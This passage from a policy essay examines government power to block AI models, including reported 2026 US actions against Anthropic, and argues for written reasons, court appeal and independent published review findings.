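A government that can block a model can use that power to punish a company it dislikes. In 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to provide a model without safeguards against use in mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Later that year, the US government ordered Anthropic on a Friday afternoon to cut off foreign users, without giving specifics about the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

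This does not show that the block was retaliation. Officials had Amazon's report, lifted the controls within three weeks, and also restricted OpenAI, which was cooperating with them. But when the government gives no detailed reasons, neither the company nor the public can tell a safety decision from a political one, and suspicion about the motive can make even a well-founded block less useful.

Officials have already used this power without a law, so declining to pass one would not take it away. A good statute would require written reasons, a published standard and a quick appeal to a court. It would not stop a determined president from applying pressure in private, but it would give the company something to show a judge. Chinese law offers little protection of this kind, and Dui Hua's suspicions about the Schellenberg case illustrate the risk when courts answer to a ruling party.

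### False reassurance

Official approval may make people careless. If a review halves the risk each time somebody uses a model, but people then use it in three times as many dangerous settings, total risk rises by half. Approval can also make a practice harder to question. Smith argued that central review helped entrench capital punishment in China, and government approval of frontier models might similarly weaken demands to slow their development.

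Companies will advertise good results. When Anthropic brought Fable back, it wrote that government testers agreed its safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". That may be true, but it is the developer's summary, and it covers the model's filters rather than everything the model might do. A reviewer should publish its own findings, including what it did not test and how confident it is, and avoid calling any model safe.

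Huxiu describes a proposal by Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, to give companies that pass an independent audit some protection from lawsuits. This would encourage developers to join a voluntary system. Under a mandatory one they have to take part anyway, so the protection would mostly remove a reason to keep looking for dangers after approval. A developer that learns of a serious flaw the day after the reviewer approves its model should be as liable for ignoring it as if there had been no review.
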